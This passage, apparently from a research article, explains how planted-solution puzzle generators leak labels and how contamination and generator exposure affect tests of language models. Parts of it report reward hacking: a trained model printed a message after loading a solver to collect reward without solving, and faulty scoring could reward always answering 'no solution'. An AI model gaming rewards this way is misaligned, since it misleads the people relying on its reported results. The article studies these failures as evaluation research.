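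Counting triangles still detects a large clique after this rewiring. By a rough calculation, a graph with 100 planted vertices has about 28,000 more triangles than expected from its degrees, an excess of more than 15 standard deviations. With 32 planted vertices, the excess is only about 0.4 standard deviations, and a cutoff on the triangle count gives the right answer about 58% of the time.

Yu, Zadik and Zhang (2024) help to explain why degrees matter so much before rewiring. In *Counting Stars is Constant-Degree Optimal For Detecting Any Planted Subgraph*, they study tests that combine counts of small patterns, such as triangles, in dense random graphs. They show that if any such test reliably detects a planted structure as the graph grows, so does a test that counts stars (one vertex and some of its neighbours), and star counts depend only on degrees. The theorem assumes that the generator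 only adds the structure to a random graph, so it doesn't apply to rewired graphs.

The generator could also look at the random graph first and plant the clique where it changes the degrees least. The algorithm in *How to hide a clique?* (2020) succeeds even when an adversary chooses the location, if the clique has at least a constant times √n vertices. Other changes to the graph may make the problem easier. Ghosal and colleagues mention that other researchers used a polynomial-time attack to break an encryption scheme that hid a clique in a modified random graph.

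### What a planted clique proves

The planted vertices prove the statement "this graph has a clique of 32 vertices". The generator can make a matching false statement by using a random graph with no planted clique. The chance that such a graph with 1,000 vertices has a clique of 32 is below one in 10⁸⁸.

If the planted clique is too small, stating that a graph contains a clique of that size doesn't distinguish planted graphs from ordinary ones. "This graph has a clique of 12 vertices" is true of a graph with a planted clique of 12, but an ordinary graph with 1,000 vertices already has about 26 million cliques of that size.

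The planted clique doesn't prove the stronger claim that the largest clique has 32 vertices. An outside vertex could happen to be connected to all 32 members, making a clique of 33. The chance of this is about one in 4 million, and the generator can check for it. Other ways for a clique of 33 or more to arise by chance are much less likely, so the claim is almost certainly true, but proving it means ruling out every set of 33 vertices.

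Some constructions guarantee that the planted clique is the largest. *(1, k)-Swap Local Search for Maximum Clique Problem* (2017) uses the 41 BHOSLIB benchmark graphs, which are made from the forced puzzles of Xu and Li's model RB. Each vertex stands for one possible value of one variable, and edges join compatible values. Two values of the same variable are never compatible, so a clique can have at most one vertex per variable. The benchmark with 59 variables and 26 values each becomes a graph with 1,534 vertices, and its planted solution is a clique of 59, the largest possible. However, anyone who notices the 59 groups can reject the claim that the largest clique has 60 vertices without finding a clique.

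A generator can also make true and false statements about a single graph, such as "vertex 17 belongs to a clique of 32 vertices". The statement is true of each planted member. It is false of an outsider unless the outsider can replace a member, or a larger coincidence puts it in another clique of 32. The generator can check every one-for-one replacement, which leaves a chance of error of about one in ten billion. The total number of edges can't reveal the label, because both statements concern the same graph. A vertex's degree still can, because a member has on average about 15 more neighbours than an outsider. The generator can remove this clue by choosing an outsider with the same degree as the member.

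### Colourings, partitions and Hamiltonian cycles

A planted five-colouring, in which every edge joins vertices of different colours, proves that five colours are enough for a graph, but not that the graph needs five. "Vertex 17 is red" describes the planted colouring, not the graph, because swapping red and blue everywhere gives another valid colouring. The claim that vertices 17 and 40 have the same colour in every valid five-colouring is either true or false, but if the graph has several essentially different colourings, the planted one may not show which.

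Suppose that 1,000 vertices have 200 of each colour and the generator draws 7,500 edges, giving the average vertex 15 neighbours. Random graphs with the same number of edges are the examples labelled "no". There are 5¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to colour the vertices, and the probability that a given colouring has no edge between two vertices of the same colour is at most 0.801⁷⁵⁰⁰. The chance that a random graph has a valid five-colouring is therefore below one in 10²⁴.

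In 2011, physicists including Aurelien Decelle and Florent Krzakala predicted that efficient methods begin to detect a planted colouring with q colours in a large sparse graph when the average number of neighbours exceeds (q − 1)², which is 16 for five colours. The example is just below this limit, but the number of triangles still gives a clue to the label. In a planted graph, two neighbours of the same vertex must both avoid its colour. They therefore share a colour a quarter of the time, compared with a fifth for two arbitrary vertices, and vertices that share a colour can't be joined. The planted graph therefore has about 527 triangles on average and the random graph about 562, with a standard deviation of about 24. A cutoff halfway between gives the right label about 77% of the time. The predicted limit applies to reliable detection in very large graphs, and a much weaker clue can spoil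 a set of labels.

In a planted partition, the generator divides the vertices into groups and makes edges more common within a group than between groups. For two equal groups, let the probability of an edge be a/n within a group and b/n between groups. Mathematicians have proved that in large graphs, an algorithm can find a division that matches the planted one better than chance if

(a − b)² > 2(a + b),

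and that otherwise no algorithm can, however long it runs. If the average vertex has ten neighbours, at least 6.6 of them must come from its own group. Below this limit, the generator knows which vertices it put together, but the graph contains too little information to recover the groups. "The generator put vertices 17 and 40 in the same group" would then have a correct label that even a perfect solver could not work out from the graph.

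A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along edges that visits every vertex exactly once. Planting one guarantees that the label "this graph has a Hamiltonian cycle" is true, but the label is uninformative for dense random graphs because almost every such graph has one anyway. With 1,000 vertices and edge probability 1/2, the average number of Hamiltonian cycles is about 10²²⁶³. A researcher who labelled the unplanted graphs "no" would get almost all of those labels wrong. A probe could still agree with the labels about 76% of the time by using only the edge count to detect whether a cycle had been planted, because planting adds about 500 edges, or 1.4 standard deviations.

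### Writing a graph as text

A language model usually receives a graph as text, often as a list of edges such as "17–40", which limits the size of the puzzle. A random graph with 1,000 vertices and edge probability 1/2 needs about 250,000 entries. With 100 vertices the list has about 2,475 entries, but the largest natural clique has about 9 or 10 vertices and √n is 10, so the supposedly hard range between these sizes disappears. The sparse colouring puzzle above needs 7,500 entries.

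The numbering of the vertices can reveal the answer. Marino and Kirkpatrick note that researchers conventionally plant the clique on the first k vertices, which makes it easy to see whether an algorithm has succeeded. This is harmless if the algorithm ignores the numbering, but a language model reads it. If the clique is on vertices 1 to 32, a sorted list of edges would begin with 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and so on up to 1–32. The chance of this in a random graph is one in 2 billion. Similarly, if a generator assigns five colours to the vertices in rotation, no edge will join two vertices whose numbers have the same last digit.

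The order and form of the entries can leak the label as well. A program that draws the random edges first and then adds the clique may put all the new edges at the end of the list. If it doesn't check which edges already exist, a clique of 32 will produce about 248 duplicates. It may also write random edges with the smaller number first and planted edges in either order. To avoid these leaks, the generator can treat planted and unplanted graphs in the same way:

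1. Finish the graph and delete duplicate edges.
2. Renumber all the vertices at random.
3. Write each edge with the smaller number first.
4. Sort the whole list.

Randomly renumbering the vertices makes every location of the clique equally likely, and Kunisky and Mao use the same step in their analysis of algorithms. Renumbering can't hide anything that doesn't depend on the numbering, such as degrees, triangles or the number of edges. In an edge list, the number of edges also determines the length of the text, so planting a clique of 100 vertices in a graph of 1,000 makes the list about 2,475 entries longer. A table with a 0 or 1 for every pair of vertices always has the same length, but the number of 1s still gives the edge count.

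## What fresh generation protects against, and what it does not

A puzzle with no label leak is still a poor test if its answer was in the model's training data. This problem, called contamination, is common with public benchmarks, whose answers are often online. For a contaminated question, a feature that tracks what appeared in the training text will match the label as well as one that tracks what the model represents as true.

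### Finishing a question from its first few words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for contamination by cutting off the ends of questions. They gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model only the opening words of a question from MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems: "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model wrote the rest of the question word for word, including the number 2²⁴, and then answered it correctly.

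Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions and answered 53.6% correctly. Meta's Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest for 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not reproduce the rest of any of the 100 questions and answered two correctly.

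A model that has memorised a question has not always memorised its answer. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and none of the 30 from 2025. But given the full questions, it solved 4 from 2024 and 5 from 2025. It also answered 4 of the 2024 questions correctly when given only 40% of the text, which suggests that it had memorised some of those answers.

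### How many puzzles a generator can make

A generator avoids contamination if it can produce far more instances than any training set could hold. Suppose it is equally likely to produce any of M instances, and the training data contain N of them. The chance that a new instance is among those N is N/M. *BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to defend a benchmark of 44 generated tasks. It puts M above 10¹⁵ and N below 10¹², so the chance is below one in a thousand.

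This bound is for a single instance. With 1,000 test questions, the same figures allow an average of one match and about a 63% chance of at least one. A single match would hardly affect the results, though, and N = 10¹² would mean the model had trained on a trillion puzzles of the same kind.

Srivastava and colleagues warn that contamination is more likely in practice than such formulas suggest, because popular items appear on the web many times. This repetition is a problem for a fixed benchmark but not for a newly drawn instance, because copies of an old puzzle don't make the generator more likely to draw it again.

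For factoring, M is the number of semiprimes (products of two primes) that the generator can make. There are 21 two-digit primes. The generator can choose any of them first and any of the other 20 second, and each product can arise in two orders, so there are 21 × 20 / 2 = 210 products. The same calculation works for longer primes:

| Digits in each prime | Number of primes | Products of two different primes |
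|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 210 |
| 4 | 1,061 | 562,330 |
| 6 | 68,906 | 2.4 billion |
| 9 | 45 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 300 | about 1.3 × 10²⁹⁷ | about 8.5 × 10⁵⁹³ |

With 300-digit primes, the chance that a trillion memorised products include a newly generated one is less than one in 10⁵⁸¹. Nine-digit primes give about 10¹⁵ possible products. With six-digit primes, someone could store every product and its factors in a file of roughly 60 gigabytes. Small instances therefore need more care, and they may be the only ones a language model can solve.

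### Old puzzles in new forms

A generator may produce fewer different puzzles than it seems to. Srivastava and colleagues count combinations of settings and random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), but two seeds can lead to the same puzzle. They claim more than 10¹⁸ instances of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. But with 3 to 12 disks, there are fewer than 800,000 legal starting positions. Naming the pegs with three of the 26 letters multiplies this by 15,600, for a total of about 12 billion puzzles with a fixed goal.

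Renaming the parts of a puzzle adds little novelty. A model that remembers a solution for pegs A, B and C can rewrite it for pegs K, Q and T. There are 2,097,152 graphs on seven numbered vertices, but only 1,044 if graphs that differ only in their numbering are counted as the same. For small puzzles, M should include only instances that differ by more than renaming. This hardly matters for large puzzles, since there are more than 10¹³³⁰ graphs with 100 vertices even after allowing for renumbering.

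*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a public library of over 100 puzzle generators and claims that no two generated instances are identical. This can't be true of every task, because one of them is 4 × 4 Sudoku, which has only 288 completed grids and fewer than 19 million possible puzzles.

A newly generated puzzle can also contain parts that appeared in training. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) checked Enigmata, a collection of 36 puzzle families with their own generators. They removed 13,664 duplicates from the training puzzles and found that 84.8% of the clue–answer pairs in the test crosswords also appeared in training crosswords. For sliding-tile puzzles, they generated new boards and confirmed that no test board was identical to a training board or a single move away from one.

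Using a fixed seed removes the protection. The standard BeyondBench test uses seed 42, so anyone can run the public code with that seed and get the same puzzles and answers. If those end up in a model's training data, the number of other puzzles the generator could have produced doesn't matter. A researcher can avoid this by drawing a new seed for each test, but the seed must be long enough. A 32-bit seed allows at most 4.3 billion different test sets.

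### Fresh arithmetic and false rewards

Wu and colleagues used a generator to investigate an odd result in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Earlier studies had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the scores were random or rewarded wrong answers, while Llama models gained little or nothing. The Qwen models may have been so good at mathematics that almost any training helped, or the training may have helped them retrieve memorised answers.

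To find out, the group wrote a generator called RandomCalculation, which makes problems by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of the five-step problems and tested it on the other 300, then repeated the experiment with ten-step problems. Because many answers are long decimals, they gave partial credit for answers close to the right one.

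With correct scores, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random scores and scores that rewarded wrong answers produced at most small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these gains faded on the ten-step problems. Reversed scores made performance collapse. The group also compared the model's responses before and after training with random scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on the new arithmetic problems, as one would expect if the model was reproducing memorized solutions to MATH-500.

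This fits the contamination explanation, but besides being new, RandomCalculation's problems are pure arithmetic and are scored with partial credit. Either of these differences from MATH-500 could change the effect of false scores. Formatting also explains part of the original gain. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 50.6% on MATH-500 with the standard chat format and 72.2% without it. The experiment with cut-off questions is more direct evidence that Qwen had memorised parts of the benchmark.

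Srivastava and colleagues let GPT-5 search the web for answers. This raised its score on MATH-500 from 78.2% to 94.6%, but on their own hardest tasks it added only 0.5 or 1.5 percentage points (their two tables differ).

### Training on the generator

A model that has never seen a particular puzzle may still have trained on thousands of others from the same program. This is generator exposure rather than instance exposure. It is becoming common because reinforcement learning needs many problems that a program can score. Stojanovski and colleagues built their library to supply such problems, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) lists 40 of the library's tasks for training. *TRON* (2026) adds 520 generators of visual puzzles.

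*SynLogic* (2025) describes generators for 35 logic tasks. Their difficulty settings range from the point where weaker models solve at most half the puzzles to the point where two strong models no longer solve any in ten attempts. Researchers who want trusted labels also need puzzles that are hard but solvable, so their test puzzles may closely resemble the training puzzles.

To measure how much exposure to a test's generator helps, Srivastava and colleagues trained models on 66,000 puzzles generated with seed 123 and tested them on the standard set from seed 42. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 36.1% to 57.4%, and more than half of the gain came from the first fifth of the training data. The team concludes that the model must have learned general methods, since the two sets shared no puzzles. However, the same programs made both sets, so a shortcut that worked on one would also work on the other.

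*SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trained models on satisfiability puzzles. Each puzzle starts as a random formula, and a language model turns its clauses into sentences of a story. The model being trained learns to write a program that passes the formula to a solver. After some preliminary training on other logic puzzles and then training on 1,575 of these, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 97.2% of 525 test puzzles from the same source, up from 14.1%. The 14.1% is misleadingly low because fewer than 20% of the original model's responses contained an answer in the required format.

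### Skill, habit and recognition

A model can learn to solve the puzzles from exposure to the generator, but this does not make the labels less reliable. If the model can work out that a formula has a solution, a feature that tracks its beliefs should match the label.

The best evidence of real skill is improvement on puzzles from other generators. Sun and Meel's model improved from 33.9% to 59.9% on Enigmata, but some of the gain came from better use of tools and answer formats. Xu and colleagues also later found faults in several of the puzzle families involved. Stojanovski and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on algorithmic puzzles, and its accuracy on algebra puzzles rose from 23.8% to 52.9%. They also report that training on their mathematics generators raised this model's score on the public MATH benchmark by 9.7 points. The MATH result is weaker evidence, because Llama-3.2-3B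 gained only 1.1 points from similar training, and Wu and colleagues had found that other Qwen2.5 models were contaminated with MATH questions.

Sun and Meel's model also shows that a skill may depend on an outside tool. The model's activations may not encode whether a formula has a solution until the solver returns a result, so researchers would need to read them after that point.

Training can also teach habits that earn rewards without solving the puzzle. In Enigmata's sliding-tile puzzle, two sign errors in the generator let through 3,070 unsolvable boards out of 6,024. A model could have earned about half of the available reward by always answering "no solution". In the two Hamiltonian path families, the scoring program never accepted "no path", so training would have discouraged that answer even when it was true. Xu and colleagues found these faults by checking the programs and data,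 not by observing a model exploit them. But Sun and Meel did see such a habit develop when they removed the reward for translating the formula correctly. Some responses merely loaded the solver and printed a message, which earned the reward for running the solver. Such a habit makes the label unreliable if the test puzzles have the same flaw as the training puzzles.

Finally, a model may learn to recognise puzzles that a program will score. This doesn't reveal the label, but it creates another candidate feature, "this answer will earn a reward". On puzzles with accurate scoring, that feature agrees with the truth, so the labels can't rule it out, but it might fail on ordinary statements that no program scores. Faulty scoring could distinguish the feature from the truth. For example, Enigmata's original scoring program for magic squares rejected every answer with a negative entry, including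 48.8% of its own reference solutions. A model trained on those scores might learn that a correct square with a negative entry earns no reward. The training studies measured how well models performed, so they don't show whether models develop such a feature.

### Changing the date, the settings or the program

A model can't have memorised a test set that was generated after its training ended, even if the seed is published. Fresh generation doesn't help when there are few possible puzzles. For example, the product of any two two-digit primes is already in old factor tables. It also doesn't remove habits the model learned from earlier puzzles, or its ability to recognise similar ones.

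A secret random seed gives the same protection against memorisation without the wait. Keeping other settings secret, such as the size of the puzzles, can also counter shortcuts that work only at a particular size. But many artifacts remain when the settings change. For example, a majority vote that a model learned on small, naively planted 3-SAT formulas would also work on larger ones.

Developers can go further by keeping part of a generator out of training. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) uses a generator that combines family relationships according to 23 rules in six groups, and reserves one group for testing. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) holds back 600 rules from a generator of abstract grid puzzles, along with all 4,800 puzzles made from them. An outside researcher usually can't do this, because the developer decides what the model trains on.

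A newly written generator protects against habits that depend on mistakes in the old program, such as the sign errors in the sliding-tile puzzle. The researcher has to change the method as well as the code, since any program that plants assignments naively will produce the same bias. If the old and new puzzles are equally hard and a model does much worse on the new ones, it was probably relying on a habit rather than skill. The new generator has to stay private, or developers may train on its puzzles too.

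Keeping a model from recognizing a test is harder. New wording can hide a familiar template, and a story can disguise a formula, as in Sun and Meel's puzzles. But a question about the factors of a 600-digit number will look like a test however the generator phrases it.

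## Experiments in which models learned the generator instead of the problem

A network that scores well on generated problems may have learned to solve them, or just what the generator's output looks like. Researchers usually check by testing it on problems from another source. Most of the experiments below date from before 2025 and used small networks trained for a single task. Current language models may do better, but the experiments still show which artifacts networks pick up and which checks reveal them. None of the experiments used planted puzzles to choose between candidate features.

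### Database queries

Yehuda and colleagues, who proved the theorem about fast generators, also ran an experiment on database queries. The task is to decide whether every answer to one query is also an answer to another, whatever the database contains. For example, everyone who matches "owns a dog and lives in Paris" also matches "owns a dog". The problem is NP-hard for long queries that share many variables.

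The group drew pairs of queries from a distribution in which the answer is "yes" about half the time, and labelled them with a theorem prover. The prover was too slow to label millions of pairs, so a program made 99 more from each labelled pair. It made each new pair by applying up to three random label-preserving rewrites to the previous one, so the last could be 297 rewrites away from the original.

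Five networks each trained on 15 million of these pairs. Their accuracy averaged 94.2% on 500,000 new pairs that the same program made from new originals. The group then made two test sets without rewriting and labelled every pair with a solver. One contained all 537,477,120 pairs in which both queries have two conditions, and the other contained 250,000 pairs with ten conditions in one query and eight in the other. Accuracy fell sharply on both sets, and further on the longer queries. The result on the short queries is worse than it looks, because always answering "no" would be right more than 90% of the time.

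Yehuda and colleagues concluded that the networks had exploited a property of the generator, but did not identify which one. The property likely came from the rewrites, because the program used different ones for "yes" and "no" pairs. One of the "yes" rewrites merges two variables of the first query into one. This can turn a "no" into a "yes", so the program could not use it freely on "no" pairs. A network might therefore have learned that queries with few distinct variables tend to be in "yes" pairs.

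Some of the fall in accuracy may come from other differences between the new test sets and the training data. The short queries had far more "no" answers, and the long ones were at or beyond the upper end of the training sizes.

### Integrals made by differentiation

Integrating a function f means finding a function F whose derivative is f. Differentiation is routine but integration can be very hard, so a generator can make a problem with a known answer by choosing F and differentiating it to get f. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, called this backward generation. They also used forward generation, which draws a random function and keeps it if the algebra program SymPy can integrate it. A third generator combined known integrals using integration by parts.

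The three kinds of problem look different. Backward problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21, while forward problems averaged 19 and their answers 50. Lample and Charton trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on different combinations of the three. They counted a problem as solved if any of the network's 50 candidate answers was correct.

| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
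|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The network trained only on backward problems learned that integration tends to make an expression shorter, which is wrong for forward problems. It failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x).

These errors differ from a label leak because the network had to write out the integral and a program checked it by differentiating. The 99.7% therefore reflects correct answers. But the network's skill was largely limited to the kind of problem its generator produced. Some skill did transfer, since the network trained on forward problems also solved some that SymPy could not.

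Lample and Charton also reported that their system solved 99.6% of 500 problems, all of them backward, while the commercial program Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called the result impressive as far as it went, but objected that the system handles only a limited subset of the problems that Mathematica can. Yehuda and colleagues cite Davis for two further criticisms, that the generated problems are not diverse enough to represent the difficulty of integration and that the relative lengths of problem and answer may reveal information.

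*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) adds that most complicated functions have no integral that can be written with the usual functions. Given such a function, the system would still produce an answer, which would always be wrong. Backward generation cannot expose this fault because every problem it makes has an answer, and planting solutions in formulas is limited in the same way.

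*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) reports that the same system, despite its nearly perfect test score, often failed when researchers changed problems slightly or combined them. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) points out that many generated expressions differ only in their constants, so splitting them randomly may not make the test problems independent of the training problems.

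A newer design uses the network only to choose the next step. In *AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024), a transformer picks an integration rule and a symbolic engine applies it, so every step is correct. After training on solutions from a search program, the transformer solved more problems than that program with half as many search steps.

### Simple logic puzzles

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) compared two generators for the same family of logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts, such as "Alice is kind", and some rules, such as "if kind and calm, then happy". The question is whether a further statement, such as "Alice is happy", follows from them. A puzzle's depth is the number of reasoning steps it needs.

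The rules-first generator draws facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The labels-first generator plants the answer by marking each adjective true or false and then drawing facts and rules that agree with those marks. Both can produce every puzzle in the family. Researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on puzzles from each generator and tested it on both. The columns show accuracy by depth.

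| Trained on | Tested on | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 66.9% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

BERT was large enough to solve these puzzles. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that each layer performed one reasoning step, and this version solved every puzzle up to depth 10. Training did not find such weights. A model trained on both generators together still got only 55.2% of the six-step puzzles right when they came from a slightly altered labels-first generator.

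One of the artifacts is the number of rules. Extra rules can make more statements follow from the facts but never fewer, so the answer is more often "true" in puzzles with many rules. Among rules-first puzzles, the answer was "true" for about half of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

To test whether BERT used the number of rules to predict the answer, the group made a set in which true and false puzzles were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. On six-step puzzles, the accuracy of the model trained on the original set fell from 95.5% to 88.3% when it was tested on the balanced set. Training on the balanced set raised accuracy on the labels-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the gap remained.

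Zhang and colleagues argue that removing all such artifacts is infeasible. Because 90.8% of the puzzles with 15 facts are true, a program that draws puzzles at random and discards the surplus must draw at least 5.5 times as many to balance true and false. Balancing the average rule length as well raises the factor to 20 for some puzzles, and adding the number of rules raises it to about 56.

This calculation applies to generators that filter puzzles after making them. A generator could avoid most of the waste by fixing the numbers of facts and rules, then building one true and one false puzzle to match. The group's broader point still holds, because designers can only balance the artifacts they have thought of.

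Much larger models have since shown better transfer between puzzle generators, as Sun and Meel's did with the help of a solver.

### Small divisors and default answers

Artifacts can also arise without planting. In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained small transformers to compute the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if n is divisible by the square of a prime. Otherwise, μ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. No known method of computing μ(n) is much faster than factoring n.

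Lowry-Duda trained networks to predict whether a whole number n is squarefree, meaning not divisible by the square of any prime. He drew n at random up to 10¹³. A network given the ordinary digits of n can easily learn to check whether 4, 9 or 25 divides it, so he gave the networks only the remainders of n on division by each of the first 100 primes. The best network was right 70.64% of the time, while always answering "yes" would be right 60.79% of the time.

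To find out where the extra ten points came from, he trained a network on only the remainders after division by 2 and 3, and it reached 70.1% accuracy. Half of all even numbers are divisible by 4, so only about 41% of even numbers are squarefree, compared with 81% of odd ones. Guessing that odd numbers are squarefree and even ones are not is therefore right about 70.3% of the time. The networks had learned that numbers divisible by a small prime are more likely to be divisible by its square.

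None of the networks could distinguish μ(n) = 1 from μ(n) = −1. This is encouraging for the question of whether a number has an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, which seems to have no similar shortcut. Pozdnyakov (2026) proves in *On (not) learning the Möbius function* that several standard training methods fail to learn μ(n) as the numbers get longer, and says that the same proof methods work for the question that counts repeats.

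The theorems cover networks that receive either remainders or digits in a prime base, and they make simplifying assumptions about training. Pozdnyakov notes that an ordinary transformer can violate these assumptions but expects it to fail too.

A test can also mislead because of the numbers the researchers choose. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 and reported that the newer one was much worse at recognising primes. But every number in the original test was prime, so "yes" was always correct. The test could not distinguish a loss of skill from a change in the model's default answer.

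For example, suppose a chatbot cannot recognise primes and answers "yes" 95% of the time. After an update, it still cannot recognise primes but answers "yes" only 5% of the time. Its accuracy on a test of only primes falls from 95% to 5%. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, its accuracy would be 50% both times.

One of the older model's answers shows that a correct "yes" can prove little. Asked whether 19,997 is prime, the model worked through a list of divisions and correctly concluded that it is, but the quotients it gave for 23, 29, 31, 41 and 43 are all wrong. For example, it wrote that 19,997 ÷ 31 is about 645.39, when it is about 645.06.

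### A network that learned to search

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT to say whether formulas have a solution. They deliberately made the surface clues as weak as possible by using matched pairs:

1. Draw random clauses one at a time, and ask a solver after each one whether the formula still has a solution.
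2. Stop when a clause removes the last solution. This formula is the "no" example.
3. Reverse one literal in that last clause to make the "yes" example.

The final step always produces a satisfiable formula. Any assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses must violate the last one, so it makes every literal in that clause false. Negating any one of those literals makes the clause true, and the assignment then satisfies the whole formula.

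With 40 variables, the two formulas in a pair differ in one literal out of about a thousand. A standard network that read the clauses as a list could not exceed 50% accuracy even on the training data. NeuroSAT represents the formula as a graph, with a point for each literal and each clause, and repeatedly passes messages along the edges. After training on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, it correctly labelled 85% of new 40-variable formulas.

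The most convincing evidence that NeuroSAT was really solving formulas came from its activations. The network keeps a list of numbers for each literal. Selsam and colleagues sorted these lists into two clusters and tried calling each cluster "true" in turn, which gave two candidate assignments. For 70% of the formulas that had a solution, one of the two worked. There are about a trillion ways to set 40 variables, so the decoding step could hardly have found a solution by trying two of them, and the network must have found it.

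NeuroSAT could also solve problems unlike those in its training data. With four times as many rounds of messages as in training, it solved 25% of the satisfiable formulas with 200 variables. It also solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable formulas translated from colouring, clique and other graph problems. The graphs were small, with ten points on average, and NeuroSAT was never competitive with ordinary solvers.

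Selsam and colleagues then trained the same architecture on different formulas, and the resulting network used a shortcut. Every "no" formula in the new training set contained one of three small contradictions, between three and nine clauses long. Each was paired with a "yes" formula that had the same clauses with one literal reversed. This network, NeuroUNSAT, labelled 100% of the test formulas correctly by recognising the contradictions. The group saw no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove that a formula has no solution.

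NeuroSAT and NeuroUNSAT both trained on pairs of formulas that differed in a single literal, but that literal was part of a recognisable pattern only in NeuroUNSAT's pairs. NeuroUNSAT's perfect score was therefore much less impressive than NeuroSAT's 85%.

Later researchers found ways to avoid labels. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) describes a network that proposes an assignment, receives a score for how well it satisfies the clauses, and tries again. On every kind of formula in the study, this network outperformed the neural network used for comparison.

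### Testing a set of labels for artifacts

Before showing the puzzles to a language model, a researcher can look for artifacts. The easiest check is to train simple classifiers on surface features. For factoring, these could be the product's last digits, its size and its remainders modulo small numbers. For formulas and graphs, they could be text length, how often each variable appears, and the edge counts that reveal large planted cliques. On 10,000 new instances with balanced labels, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so accuracy of 52% almost certainly indicates a leak.

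The result depends on which counts the researcher gives the classifier. For example, the total numbers of plain and negated literals are almost useless for detecting naive planting in 3-SAT, because the planted assignment is random. To find the 4/7 bias, the classifier has to compare appearances of the same variable, and even that comparison does not detect parity planting.

Building the true and false instances as matched pairs removes leaks from overall counts, including ones the researcher has not thought of. Both members of a pair should go on the same side of the train/test split, since a classifier that has memorised one could otherwise use it to label the other. Pairs cannot prevent a leak in the detail that differs, as NeuroUNSAT showed, because the generator may change that detail in a recognisable way.

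A second generator can reveal artifacts that affect only the first. The researcher trains a classifier on one and tests it on the other, then swaps them. Both tests are necessary because a classifier may transfer well in only one direction. On two-step logic puzzles, BERT scored 99.3% when trained on rules-first puzzles and tested on labels-first ones, but 53.0% when the two were swapped. The method misses any artifact that the generators share, such as the one in both of Zhang and colleagues' generators, where puzzles with more rules were more likely to be true. A low score can also result from harder puzzles or a different proportion of "yes" answers, rather than from an artifact.

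Random instances labelled by a solver contain no traces of planting. A test on such instances showed that the networks in the database experiment had learned the generator. The researcher should match these instances to the planted ones in size and report accuracy separately for "yes" and "no", so that a model that defaults to one answer does not appear to solve the problem. Solvers limit the test to small instances, which may not have the same artifacts as the large ones the researcher wants to use. Random instances can also contain clues of their own, as the squarefree numbers did.

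Plotting accuracy against instance size can help show whether a model is solving the problem or using a shortcut. Solving usually gets harder as instances grow, while many statistical clues get stronger. At density 6, a program that compares the signs of repeated variables can separate naively planted formulas from random ones about 93% of the time with 125 variables and over 99% with 500. In contrast, NeuroSAT without extra rounds of messages solved 70% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables but under 10% of those with 200.

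Reasoning depth, like puzzle size, can help show whether a model is using a shortcut. When BERT trained on labels-first puzzles and took the rules-first test, its accuracy rose from 53.0% at two steps to 69.2% at six, which would be odd if it were reasoning step by step. Neither measure is conclusive. Some shortcuts, such as spotting a contradiction among the clauses, also get less accurate as puzzles grow, and a model whose accuracy stays steady might have a fast method or call a solver.

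Finally, the researcher can ask the model for a witness, such as a factor, a satisfying assignment or the members of a clique, and check it with a program. A model that can only detect traces of planting will usually fail. A model that gives a correct witness has the answer, but it may have used an artifact to find it, as the majority vote does on dense, naively planted formulas. Checking can be difficult for some problems. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) notes that even checking an integral by differentiating it depends on software that simplifies the result well.

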